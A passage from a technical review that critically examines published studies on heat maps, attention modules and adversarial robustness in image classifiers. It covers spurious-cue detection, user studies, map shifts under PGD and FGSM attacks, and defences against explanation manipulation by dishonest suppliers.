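The maximum index is also biased towards small objects. For the supervised network on easy images, it was 0.88 where the box covered at most 40 of the 196 patches and 0.51 where the box covered more than 120. Random influence would also produce a bias in this direction, since the most influential patch would lie outside a 20-patch box 90 percent of the time (176/196). Kang and colleagues take this bias as a sign that the index is better at finding spurious cues around small objects. The average index showed the opposite pattern, rising from 0.37 for the smallest boxes to 0.64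 for the largest.

Some findings are credible despite this. In several photographs, the most influential patches lay on a watermark. The classes "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the three highest maximum scores among easy images for all three networks. Singla and Feizi's workers had also judged all five top channels for "space bar" spurious. A space bar is a small part of a keyboard, so the networks probably recognise the keyboard.

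Deleting single patches misses cues that repeat. If a lake fills 100 patches and any ten of them are enough to suggest a waterbird, removing one changes nothing, so the lake appears to have no influence. Deleting the whole lake would reveal its influence. The indices also count everything inside the box as relevant, so a watermark across the object lowers the score. In a case study on mammograms, Kang and colleagues used the whole breast as the relevant region, which would hide a skin marker placed on it.

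### Whether people find the fault

In an audit, a person usually has to notice that something is wrong with a map. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) asked 180 people without a background in computer vision to predict when a bird classifier would be right or wrong. One group saw only images and predictions, five groups also saw heat maps (including Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad), and three saw explanations based on concepts or contrasting cases. The people with heat maps did not predict significantly better than those with no explanation. Concept-based explanations from TCAV did improve predictions, as did counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer.

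Akula and Zhu then showed people predictions from AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on images that all three had classified correctly, and asked them to rate the networks' reliability. Heat maps again gave no advantage. This test is closer to an audit, because people could not identify the weaker network from the predictions alone.

Akula and Zhu's evidence does not fully support their title. All five kinds of heat map they tested were attribution maps, so the study did not test attention weights. With about 20 people per group, it could also have missed a modest benefit, and they describe the main comparison without giving the scores. They also did not plant a fault for participants to find.

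*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier study by Adebayo and others, used faulty classifiers, including dog-breed classifiers that relied on the background. The maps could identify this cue when the researchers knew about it, but Adebayo and colleagues later summarised the study as showing that people struggled to diagnose errors using the maps.

The 2022 study repeated the design with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some were warned about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

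| Shown with the predictions | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the spurious network. People who saw heat maps gave it a 3, compared with a 4 from those who saw no explanations, but a 3 is closer to indecision than to finding a fault. Influential training images made people equally hesitant about both networks.

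Only the people who had both the warning and TCAV rated the spurious network below the middle of the scale. TCAV tests a named concept, so a reader does not have to spot the cue in a picture. The warning did not improve SmoothGrad readers' ratings, even though they knew what might be wrong. They could have tested the suspected cue by adding it to a few photographs of other breeds and checking whether the predictions changed.

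## Comparing maps before and after an adversarial perturbation

A planted tag looks the same in every image, so someone who has found it once knows what to look for. But an attacker computes a new perturbation for each image, usually one too faint to see. Several research groups have compared heat maps before and after an attack to find out how it misled the classifier. A common explanation is that attacks draw the network's attention away from the object. If that is right, an attention module that kept its weights on the object might protect the classifier, and a shift in the map might reveal an attack.

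### How to make the comparison

The auditor first fixes the attack, the number of steps and the perturbation size $\varepsilon$. Large perturbations can change a map simply by degrading the image. For pixel values from 0 to 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 is about 2.6 grey levels on a 0–255 scale, while 0.32 is about 82 levels, a large change.

An attribution map explains the score of one chosen class, usually the predicted one. A successful attack changes the prediction, so the maps before and after the attack explain different scores and may differ even if little has changed inside the network.

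Suppose that, on a 2 × 2 grid, a plumage channel is 4.0 at a bird's head, a water channel is 1.9 in each of the two bottom cells, and both are zero elsewhere. The landbird score is the average of the plumage channel (1.00), and the waterbird score is the average of the water channel (0.95). An attack lowers the plumage value to 3.9 and raises the water values to 2.0. The scores become 0.975 and 1.00, and the prediction changes to "waterbird". No activation changes by more than 6 percent, but the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class moves from the head to the bottom row, with no overlap. Both before and after the attack, the landbird map highlights the head and the waterbird map highlights the water.

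*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. It made an Inception-v3 network classify a photograph of a mountain bike as a goldfish, a Maltese dog or a tabby cat, and the class activation maps for the three altered images highlighted completely different areas. Xiao and colleagues infer that the attack can mislead the network's attention. But nearly 90 percent of the pixel movement was on the bike, whichever class the attack targeted, and the maps may have differed because each was for a different class. A goldfish map of the original photograph would have been a useful comparison, since it might already have highlighted the same area as the goldfish map made after the attack.

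*Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2021) compares Grad-CAM maps for different classes, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Under PGD, the map for the predicted class stayed in the same region. The map for the true class was strongly distorted, and the map for the wrong class moved close to where the true-class map had been. An attack that strongly changes a few pixels had nearly the opposite effect. It distorted the map for the predicted class and caused little change in the map for the true class. The paper shows example images without measurements, so it is unclear how general these effects are. Even so, a report that maps were "stable" or "shifted" is hard to interpret unless it names the class.

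The weights that an attention module computes belong to no class, so they avoid this difficulty.

The auditor can measure the change by computing the IoU of the $k$ highest cells in each map. The result depends on $k$. On an 8 × 8 grid, the average IoU of two random selections is 0.04 when each has 5 cells and 0.31 when each has 30.

The auditor also needs to know how much the map changes when no attack succeeds. Failed attacks give one comparison, though the images on which they fail may differ from the others to begin with. Adding random noise of equal size, which raises or lowers each pixel by $\varepsilon$ at random, allows a comparison on the same images. If the noise changes the map as much as the attack does, the change in the map cannot explain why the attack succeeded.

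There are four possible outcomes:

| Decision | Map | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The attack moved the evidence, or the map now explains another class |
| Changes | Stays | The attack changed the features inside the same region |
| Stays | Changes | Someone altered the map separately, or the map is sensitive to noise |
| Stays | Stays | The classifier resists this attack, or the attack was too weak |

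### Maps that shift along with the decision

Wu, Sang and colleagues (2018), in *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation*, measured the shift on 38,245 ImageNet validation images that an Inception-v3 network had classified correctly. They used an attack called StepLL, which takes one step towards the class that the network considers least likely, $y_{LL}$:

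$$x_{adv} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y_{LL})\big)$$

The attack changed 74.1 percent of the predictions. Wu and colleagues compared the highest cells of the 8 × 8 Grad-CAM maps before and after the attack. The last column gives the IoU expected for random selections.

| Cells kept | IoU, successful attacks | IoU, failed attacks | IoU by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.393 | 0.574 | 0.04 |
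| 10 | 0.490 | 0.677 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.609 | 0.766 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.676 | 0.807 | 0.31 |

The maps changed more when the attack succeeded at every setting, but the difference was modest. Two maps that share three of their five highest cells have an IoU of 0.43, and two that share four have an IoU of 0.67. Successful and failed attacks therefore differ by less than one of the five cells on average, and even a failed attack usually displaces at least one.

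The choice of class could account for some or all of this difference. Wu and colleagues do not specify which class their maps explain, but their figures label each map with the predicted class. If they used that class throughout, the class being explained changed after every successful attack but no failed one. They also did not test random noise.

The analysis was repeated with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on randomly altered copies of an image. With eight image regions kept, the overlap was 0.138 after successful attacks and 0.212 after failed ones. Both values are low, but LIME can give different maps for the same image because it samples randomly. Running LIME twice on each unattacked image would have shown how much of the change came from the attack.

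Repeating the attack step moved the maps further:

| Rounds of attack | Predictions changed (%) | IoU, successful attacks | IoU, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.1 | 0.451 | 0.643 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 0.277 | 0.605 |
| 3 | 98.1 | 0.209 | 0.547 |

Wu and colleagues think this explains why repeated attacks are stronger. But between the second and third rounds, the overlap fell by a quarter while the share of changed predictions rose by only 1.3 percentage points, so the maps kept changing after nearly all the decisions had changed. The images were also visibly different after three rounds, which would be expected to change the maps.

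A map that covers the object well before the attack offers little protection. The map's average IoU with the box around the object was 0.647 for images on which the attack succeeded and 0.701 for the others. The attack succeeded on 82.8 percent of the 5,857 images with an IoU below 0.5, compared with about 72.5 percent of the rest. Among these low-IoU images, average confidence in the correct class was higher when the attack succeeded (0.89) than when it failed (0.79), although Wu and colleagues also link poor coverage to low confidence.

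When the attacks were also designed to move the map, the network's accuracy fell from 13.6 to 10.8 percent under FGSM and from 3.8 to 3.3 percent under StepLL. This suggests that moving the map contributes to the errors, but the attacks caused most of the accuracy loss without it.

### A defence that holds the map in place

If shifts in the map caused the errors, training a network to keep its map from shifting should prevent many of them. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding two terms to adversarial training. One hides the highlighted region and rewards the network if its output then changes a lot, which encourages the map to cover everything that matters. The other penalises differences between the maps of the original and attacked images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

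| Training | No attack | StepLL | Iterated FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.25 | 3.65 | 42.87 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial, with StepLL | 78.67 | 66.29 | 43.74 | 1.29 | 0.02 |
| With both map terms, StepLL | 80.85 | 76.59 | 60.29 | 7.93 | 0.36 |

The defence works fairly well against the attack used in training but fails against PGD, where its accuracy is 0.36 percent, or 36 correct answers on 10,000 test images. The PGD perturbation was unusually large for CIFAR-10, at 0.1 or about 25 grey levels, when 8 is a common choice. Even so, the paper's claim of "superior defense performance" on this dataset is true only compared with networks that had failed completely.

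Some of the gain probably comes from Wu and colleagues' use of two rounds of StepLL in training, rather than from the map terms. With one round, their full method reached 62.4 percent accuracy against StepLL, below the 66.3 percent for adversarial training without the map terms. With two rounds, it reached 76.6 percent. The map terms probably also contribute, since accuracy fell when they removed either one.

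The results on other datasets are also mixed. On MNIST, adding the terms to PGD training raised accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 88.4 to 90.1 percent. On ImageNet, the method reached 34.1 percent accuracy under iterated FGSM, compared with 10.9 percent for an existing defence, but under StepLL it reached only 53.8 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for the same defence. Wu and colleagues report no PGD results for ImageNet.

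They also did not measure the maps of the defended CIFAR-10 network under PGD. If those maps had stayed stable while accuracy fell to 0.36 percent, that would have been strong evidence that a stable map does not protect the decision. If the maps had moved, that would have shown only that the training failed to keep them stable.

### The module's own weights under attack

Two studies plotted the weights of an attention module instead of an attribution map. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined a melanoma classifier with two spatial attention modules. Its designers had used marked regions of interest to steer the weights towards the lesion. Accuracy fell from 87.5 to 10.8 percent after one PGD step with $\varepsilon = 2/255$, and to 0.0 percent after four steps with $\varepsilon = 4/255$. Because the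 classifier has only two classes, zero accuracy means that the attack could reverse every correct diagnosis.

In the one image that Xu and colleagues show, the highest weights in both modules moved from the lesion to irrelevant parts of the picture. This happened under PGD and under a second attack, in which a trained network generates the perturbation. A change in the predicted class cannot explain the movement, because these weights are not computed for a particular class. But the PGD attack used for the image, with 40 steps and $\varepsilon = 5/255$, was stronger than the four-step attack used for the accuracy figures, which already reduced accuracy to zero. The weights might have moved less under the weaker attack.

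Xu and colleagues conclude that attention modules make networks more vulnerable, but their comparison can't establish this because it doesn't include the melanoma network without its modules. Other design choices also matter a great deal. Under the same four-step attack, accuracy was 52.8 percent for VGG19, 36.2 percent for ResNet-50 and 15.3 percent for ResNet-152.

Adversarial training raised the melanoma classifier's accuracy under attack to 80.2 percent, and two variants designed by Xu and colleagues raised it to 82.4 and 82.8 percent. They also reported that one variant never changed its prediction between neighbouring frames of gradually blurred, rotated or otherwise altered images. A classifier that labels everything harmless would also never change its prediction, so this result is impressive only if the variant still distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles. Accuracy alone cannot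 show that it does if most of the test images are harmless, because a classifier that labels everything harmless would then be right most of the time.

In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) built a classifier whose attention weights are harder to bypass than those of modules inside a ResNet block, because no shortcut carries the features past the attention step. A ResNet-152 turns the image into a 28 × 28 grid of features, and a recurrent network then attends to the grid up to 16 times. Each time, it computes four softmax maps, one per head, and receives only the four weighted averages of the features, which it uses to compute the next maps.

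Zoran and colleagues trained the networks adversarially and attacked them with PGD at $\varepsilon = 16/255$, targeting a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network | PGD steps in training | No attack | 10-step attack | 1,000-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10 | 70.66 | 53.48 | 29.50 |
| Attention, 2 glances | 10 | 72.30 | 55.08 | 33.97 |
| Attention, 16 glances | 10 | 72.54 | 57.45 | 38.70 |
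| ResNet-152 | 30 | 63.62 | 53.30 | 36.18 |
| Attention, 16 glances | 30 | 64.55 | 55.08 | 46.11 |

The network with attention did better in every comparison, but attention may not have been the cause. Zoran and colleagues also enlarged the feature grid from the usual 7 × 7, and the plain ResNet-152 may have kept the smaller one. The advantage was also small when any wrong class counted as a success for the attacker. After 200 steps of that attack, with a perturbation of the same size, accuracy was 9.8 percent with attention and 6.3 percent for ResNet-152.

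Zoran and colleagues show the attention maps for one attack with the target class "bloodhound". Some heads moved to a group of branches in the background, while others stayed on the main object. On close inspection, the branches in the attacked image looked slightly like a bloodhound. The heads were arguably working as trained, since the attack had put evidence for a dog into the background and the attention weights shifted towards it, though Zoran and colleagues describe this as distracting the attention. The shifted map was informative in this case because it showed where the altered evidence was.

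Neither study tested whether the shifted weights caused the error. An auditor could test this by applying the original image's attention weights to the attacked image. In the earlier landbird example, the plumage and water features are 4 and 3, and their weights are 0.9 and 0.5. The margin is the weighted plumage value minus the weighted water value. Suppose an attack changes the features to 3.6 and 3.4 and the weights to 0.6 and 0.8.

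| Features from | Weights from | Values after the module | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | Original image | 3.60, 1.50 | 2.10 |
| Attacked image | Original image | 3.24, 1.70 | 1.54 |
| Original image | Attacked image | 2.40, 2.40 | 0 |
| Attacked image | Attacked image | 2.16, 2.72 | −0.56 |

Restoring the original weights corrects the prediction, so the error depended on the shift in attention. If the attack had changed the features to 2 and 4, the original weights would have given a margin of $1.8 - 2.0 = -0.2$, and the classifier would have been wrong even with its attention unchanged. With the sequential network, the auditor would have to restore the maps of all 16 glances, since each glance depends on the ones before it.

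### Lost accuracy with unchanged maps

Wasserman (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, found cases where accuracy collapsed but the map did not shift, unlike in the melanoma study. Wasserman trained ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2 networks, with and without a soft attention block near the output, on three tasks: classifying skin lesions, detecting diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, and detecting collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays. Wasserman then attacked all the test images with PGD perturbations of increasing size and compared Grad-CAM maps for a selected sample.

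| Network and task | Clean accuracy, without and with attention | Effect of attention under attack | Maps under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, skin | 0.905, 0.88 | clearly better | unchanged |
| ResNet-50, retina | 0.832, 0.818 | better at large sizes | unchanged |
| ResNet-50, chest | slightly higher without | slightly worse, then equal | sometimes very different without attention |
| InceptionResNetV2, skin | within 0.01 | nearly equal | often nearly inverted |
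| InceptionResNetV2, retina | within 0.01 | nearly equal | often nearly inverted |
| InceptionResNetV2, chest | within 0.01 | clearly worse | less affected |

On skin lesions, the smallest perturbation (0.00125) lowered the accuracy of the plain ResNet-50 by 24 percent. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that perturbation is about a third of a grey level, so saving the image in an ordinary format would remove most of it. At 0.01, the plain network got every image wrong, while the network with attention was still better than random guessing. The Grad-CAM maps did not change in either network.

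A map can stay the same during such a collapse because it shows location and not content. Suppose one channel responds to signs of melanoma and another to signs of a harmless mole, and both are active only on the lesion. An attack that lowers the melanoma channel from 3 to 2 and raises the other from 2 to 3 can reverse the diagnosis, and the map for the predicted class will look the same. Wasserman noticed that the perturbations of the retinal images contained dark blotches inside the eye. These might imitate the haemorrhages or pale "cotton-wool spots" that doctors look for, which would fit this explanation, but this is a guess from a few pictures, as Wasserman more or less acknowledges.

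The unchanged maps are weaker evidence than they appear. Wasserman judged them by eye, gives no overlap scores, and doesn't specify which class the maps were for or how large the perturbation was. Maps for the predicted class might have stayed in place while those for the true class changed, as Kotyan and Vargas found under PGD. A retina also fills much of the photograph, so the highlighted area has little room to shift.

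The attention block doesn't seem to determine whether the maps change after a perturbation. With and without it, the maps stayed stable in ResNet-50 on skin and retina images and were often nearly inverted in InceptionResNetV2. Sharply focused maps did not indicate robustness. The chest X-ray networks with attention had the most focused maps, yet the InceptionResNetV2 version performed worse than random guessing at perturbations above 0.00125, while the network without attention remained usable up to 0.005.

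Wasserman describes attention as a "reliable and effective strategy" for improving robustness, but it clearly helped in only two of the six comparisons and clearly hurt in one. The largest claimed gain, 2,700 percent, comes from an extreme case, retinal images at $\varepsilon = 0.32$, where accuracy was over 20 times higher with attention than without. Accuracy with attention was at most about 82 percent, so accuracy without it must have been roughly 4 percent or less, and dividing by such a small number can give a very large ratio.

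The chest X-ray result for ResNet-50 is also suspicious, because both versions had an accuracy of exactly 0.805 under the same extreme perturbation. They may have been predicting the more common class for nearly every image, which would make them hard to attack but useless for diagnosis. This remains uncertain because Wasserman reports only overall accuracy.

Dropout, which switches off random features during training, could explain some of the gain for ResNet-50, because only the attention version used it. Attention brought almost no gain with InceptionResNetV2, where Wasserman describes dropout only for the plain version. The block also passes an unweighted copy of its input to the classifier, so the classifier can rely on features that the attention weights suppress. Wasserman didn't bypass the block or retrain the plain ResNet-50 with dropout, either of which would have helped identify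 the cause.

### Changed maps with unchanged decisions

Someone can also alter a map while keeping the predictions almost the same, by changing either the image or the network's trained weights. In *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, Rieger and Hansen (2020) discuss this as "fairwashing", in which a company hides a discriminatory feature behind a harmless-looking explanation. This risk makes premise 6, that nobody has altered the map separately from the decision, a practical concern for auditors.

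Rieger and Hansen's defence is to average the maps from several attribution methods, after scaling each map to sum to one. With $E_j$ for the map from method $j$, $\bar E$ for the average of $J$ maps and $\hat E$ for a hypothetical true explanation,

$$\frac1J\sum_j \lVert E_j-\hat E\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar E-\hat E\rVert^2 + \frac1J\sum_j \lVert E_j-\bar E\rVert^2$$

The squared error of the average map is therefore never larger than the mean squared error of the individual methods' maps. If the true value at a position is 0.5 and three methods give 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, their squared errors are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.07. The average of the three values is 0.6, which has a squared error of only 0.01. The second method is just as accurate, but an auditor would not have known which method to choose. If the manipulation causes the same error in every method's map, the last term is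 zero and averaging does not reduce the error.

In tests on 100 images with a VGG-16 network, manipulations aimed at guided backpropagation transferred poorly to layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the class score among the inputs layer by layer. The average of three methods was also harder to manipulate than any single one, even when the attacker knew which methods it contained.

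Some of this stability may come from guided backpropagation, one of the three methods, whose maps depend only weakly on what a network has learned. Including it could make the average change less and also make it less informative about the classifier.

The defence also assumes that the attacker can change only the image. Rieger and Hansen consider this the more realistic case, and note that in earlier work, changing the network's weights affected all the attribution methods considered. A supplier who submits a network for audit controls those weights, so averaging protects an auditor much better against altered images than against a dishonest supplier.

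Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, changed the training instead. They wanted the gradient to keep its direction when the image changes slightly. Locally, this holds for a function of the form

$$f(x) = \sigma(\phi^T x), \qquad \nabla f(x) = \sigma'(\phi^T x)\,\phi$$

Here $\sigma$ is any increasing function and $\phi$ is a fixed vector that serves as the explanation. A small change to $x$ changes the gradient's length but not the relative importance of the pixels. Tang and colleagues approximated this behavior by training the network to give the same output when an image moves at right angles to $\phi$, in directions that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

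They compared the maps before and after manipulation with those of an earlier defence, which smooths the network's ReLUs. The table gives rank correlations for Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) when the manipulation was meant to hide the most important pixels. A value of 1 means the order of the pixels did not change.

| Size of manipulation | Tang and colleagues' training | Smoothed ReLUs only | Accuracy with their training |
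|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.766 | 0.708 | 0.884 |
| 0.04 | 0.715 | 0.622 | 0.878 |
| 0.08 | 0.686 | 0.536 | 0.870 |

The training helped most against large manipulations, but a correlation of 0.69 still allows considerable changes. On MNIST, the correlation at 0.08 was 0.783, compared with 0.705 for smoothing alone. The networks had only two convolutional layers and the images were only 28 × 28 pixels, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well on photographs. An honest developer could use the method, but it has to be part of the training, so it is of little help to someone auditing a finished network.

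Both defences protect attribution maps, but a supplier could also manipulate a module's attention weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment with imitator text classifiers suggests. An auditor who distrusts the supplier can test the classifier without a map by swapping the backgrounds in a set of photographs and counting how many predictions change.

### What a shifted or stable map supports

When an attribution map changes after an attack, the auditor should first redraw both maps for the same class. If the difference disappears, the maps differed only because they were drawn for different classes. If it remains, the attack changed which parts of the image the network uses as evidence for that class, though that change may not have caused the error. A shift in a module's attention weights shows that the attack affected the module, and restoring the original attention weights shows whether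 the decision depended on the shift.

Wasserman's skin-lesion networks lost much of their accuracy under attack while their maps stayed the same, so a stable map is not evidence that an attack failed. At most, it suggests that the attack worked within the region already highlighted. It also doesn't show that this region was the right one. A classifier that relies on a lake in the background can keep its prediction after a failed attack, with its map still highlighting the lake.

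If neither the map nor the decision changes, the auditor should try a stronger attack before drawing any conclusion about robustness. In Zoran and colleagues' tests, the first ResNet-152 classified 53.5 percent of images correctly after 10 steps of PGD, but only 29.5 percent after 1,000.

Using a shifted map to detect attacks in practice is harder still, because a hospital that receives an altered X-ray has no clean copy to compare it with. Even with a copy, the hospital would need a threshold that separates successful attacks from harmless changes. Wu and colleagues' averages of 0.393 and 0.574 are not enough to set one, because they do not show how much the values vary between images.

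## Attention modules and robustness to attack

An attention module that keeps its weights on the object might make the classifier harder to fool. Wasserman's medical networks gave mixed results, and the advantage of Zoran and colleagues' sequential model may have come from its finer feature grid. A cleaner test is to train the same network with and without a module and attack both. The attack has to work properly on both, because if it gets stuck on one for technical reasons, that network will look robust when it isn't.

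### ResNet-50 with and without CBAM

Agrawal, Sonbhadra and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Attention on Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Models*, compared ResNet-50 with and without CBAM on three datasets of small images. They describe no adversarial training. Under an FGSM attack with a perturbation of 0.05, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.37 percent with CBAM and 13.57 percent without. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was higher with CBAM, at 19.29 percent compared with 13.4 percent without. They suggest that the effect of attention depends on the number of classes.

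These perturbations are large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.05 is about 13 grey levels, and the limit of 0.2 that Agrawal and colleagues set for PGD is 51 grey levels. The usual figure for such images is 8.

The paper's PGD attack moves each pixel by 0.01 per step. Starting from the original image, five steps can move a pixel by at most 0.05, ten by 0.1 and twenty by 0.2, so each run has an FGSM attack of matching size. This pairing is not in the paper. The table gives accuracy in percent, with PGD accuracy calculated as 100 minus the reported error.

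| Dataset and network | FGSM 0.05 | PGD, 5 steps | FGSM 0.1 | PGD, 10 steps | FGSM 0.2 | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 13.57 | 0.02 | 12.40 | 0 | 11.34 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, CBAM | 0.37 | 0 | 1.79 | 0 | 5.95 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, plain | 42.42 | 4.32 | 6.63 | 0 | 6.73 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, CBAM | 17.59 | 0 | 6.85 | 0 | 6.89 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, plain | 13.40 | 0.17 | 4.20 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |
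| CIFAR-100, CBAM | 19.29 | 12.60 | 5.43 | 6.59 | 1.39 | 2.84 |

On CIFAR-10, the plain network's lead disappears when the attacker takes five small steps instead of one large one. Neither network is robust enough at this size for a useful comparison, and the 13.57 percent mostly reflects how crude FGSM is.

In the last row, for CBAM on CIFAR-100, one FGSM step unexpectedly causes more errors than ten PGD steps. The PGD attack leaves an error of 93.41 percent, while an FGSM step of 0.1 gives 94.57 percent. At 0.2, the errors are 97.16 percent for PGD and 98.61 percent for FGSM. An iterated attack can adjust its direction after every step, so it should cause more errors than a single step, as it does against the plain network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this pattern among the signs that something is wrong with the gradients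 the attack follows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini and others, 2019) gives evaluators the same warning.

Alternatively, PGD may simply have needed more steps. An attack that changes direction covers less than its maximum distance, and the error was still rising between 10 and 20 steps. In that case too, the reported accuracy is too high. If PGD instead started from a random point within its limit of 0.2, all three runs should be compared with FGSM at 0.2, and PGD would look even weaker.

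In the same study, Agrawal and colleagues ran transfer attacks, which compute the perturbation on one network and apply it to another. FGSM perturbations of 0.05 computed on a VGG-16 lowered the CBAM network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 15.74 percent, compared with 19.29 percent when the perturbations were computed from its own gradients. This is a second warning sign, because an attacker who knows the network should not do worse than one who doesn't. The plain network scored 16.23 percent under the same transfer attack, so the CBAM network no longer had an advantage.

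The accuracies on unperturbed images raise a further doubt, because they should not depend on the attack, yet they vary between the CIFAR-10 comparisons. The CBAM network's clean accuracy is 80.4 percent in the white-box results, but 74.52 and 72.55 percent in two of the transfer comparisons. The plain network's varies from 83.03 to 74.22 percent. These may be different training runs or different subsets of the test images, but Agrawal and colleagues do not explain the variation. The CIFAR-100 figures are consistent.

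So the CIFAR-100 advantage is poor evidence that CBAM protects a classifier, and the theory about the number of classes rests on a single dataset with more than ten classes. It would help to rerun the test with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes two versions of PGD and one method that doesn't use gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks.

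A model that seems partly robust to one attack can fail completely under a stronger one. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) re-examined a report that the transformer DeiT-B kept 13.1 percent accuracy when an attacker controlled a 16 × 16 pixel square in the top left corner. They used a stronger version of PGD that directly lowers the classification margin, and accuracy fell to zero.

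### SE blocks in networks built for robustness

Designers of robust networks have tested squeeze-and-excitation (SE) more carefully than CBAM, but their findings conflict. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that simply adding SE lowered robustness on CIFAR-10. *RobArch* (2023) lists SE among the components that contribute significantly to robustness, and *Robust Principles* (2023) found that SE raised clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

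*Robust Principles* attributes the conflict to SE's reduction ratio $r$. Robustness fell as $r$ rose, and at ratios above 32 the network was less robust than one without SE. Both favourable studies used a ratio of 4 instead of the usual 16. This explanation may be right, but a lower ratio also makes the module bigger, so the benefit could come from the extra capacity. The module's two matrices have $2C^2/r$ parameters, which for 256 channels is 32,768 at $r = 4$ and 8,192 at $r = 16$.

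The type of attack may also matter. *EasyRobust* (2025) reports that SE lowered a ResNet-50's robust accuracy by 1.34 percent under AutoAttack, with a similar result for ResNet-101. We can learn little from any of these results about attending to the object, since SE does not assign weights to positions.

### Larger weights on more stable positions

A module with spatial weights gives a more direct test. In *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, Liu and JaJa (2018) added such a module to an adversarially trained residual network. Their module works like the one by Jetley and colleagues, except that it scores each position with a small neural network instead of a dot product.

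They also tried a feature penalty, which raises the training loss when an attack changes an image's final features. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8 grey levels. CW is an attack by Carlini and Wagner that targets the margin.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 200 steps | CW, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 80.79 | 39.72 | 38.64 | 39.98 |
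| With attention | 82.43 | 41.40 | 40.72 | 40.31 |
| With feature penalty | 79.52 | 44.25 | 43.70 | 42.87 |
| With both | 81.20 | 45.20 | 44.54 | 44.26 |

This evaluation passes the checks that the CBAM comparison failed. More attack steps lower accuracy until it levels off, and transfer attacks are weaker than direct ones. Attention adds about two points of accuracy under PGD but only 0.33 under CW, while the feature penalty adds three to five. In a network three times as wide, attention added about 1.6 points under both attacks. The benefit seems real but small. It may not come from the attention weights, because Liu and JaJa also replaced the usual average pooling with a new convolutional layer to summarize the whole image for the module.

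To show why attention helps, Liu and JaJa ranked 64 "features" by the distance between each one's values for the clean and attacked images. Features that changed less had larger attention weights. These features must be positions rather than channels, because the module computes one weight per position and none per channel. The number 64 fits both, since the last block of their smaller network has 64 channels and, with the usual downsampling of a 32 × 32 image, 8 × 8 = 64 positions.

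The module therefore gives more weight to places whose feature vectors are stable. Stable places aren't necessarily informative, since a patch of blue sky could have very stable features but not help determine whether the image shows a cat. Measuring stability by absolute distance also favours weak activations. A vector of length 1 that moves by 0.8 ranks as more robust than a vector of length 10 that moves by 2, although the first has changed by 80 percent and the second by 20 percent.

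A position's high weight may even be the cause of its stability rather than the result. Adversarial training acts on the weighted average of the positions, so it pushes the network to stabilise each position roughly in proportion to its weight. This pressure is strong for a position with a weight of 0.2 and almost absent for one with a weight of 0.001. The heavily weighted positions could therefore have ended up the most stable even if the module had chosen them at random.

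Liu and JaJa offer only example images as evidence that their attention weights fall on the object. They quantified a related claim, that the model's input gradients look like the object, by testing whether a network could classify the gradient maps. The network, which scored 88.79 percent on ordinary test images, correctly classified 30.32 percent of the maps from their model and 26.78 percent of those from plain adversarial training. Guessing would score 10 percent. Their model did better, but 30.32 percent is too low to support their description of it as "almost ideally aligned" with the salient content.

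### Object-centred attention after adversarial training

Adversarial training by itself seems to move a transformer's attention towards the object. Croce and Hein plotted the class token's attention in the last layer of DeiT-S, a transformer about the size of a ResNet-50. The maps of the six heads were sparse and looked much alike after ordinary training, but after adversarial training the heads attended to different parts of the object. They show only a few images and give no overlap score, though the contrast in those images is clear.

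The networks with attention produced tidier maps but were no more robust than networks without it. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images for adversarially trained networks. They were trained against an $\ell_\infty$ attack, which limits the change to each pixel (here to 4 grey levels). None were trained against the $\ell_2$ attack, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes.

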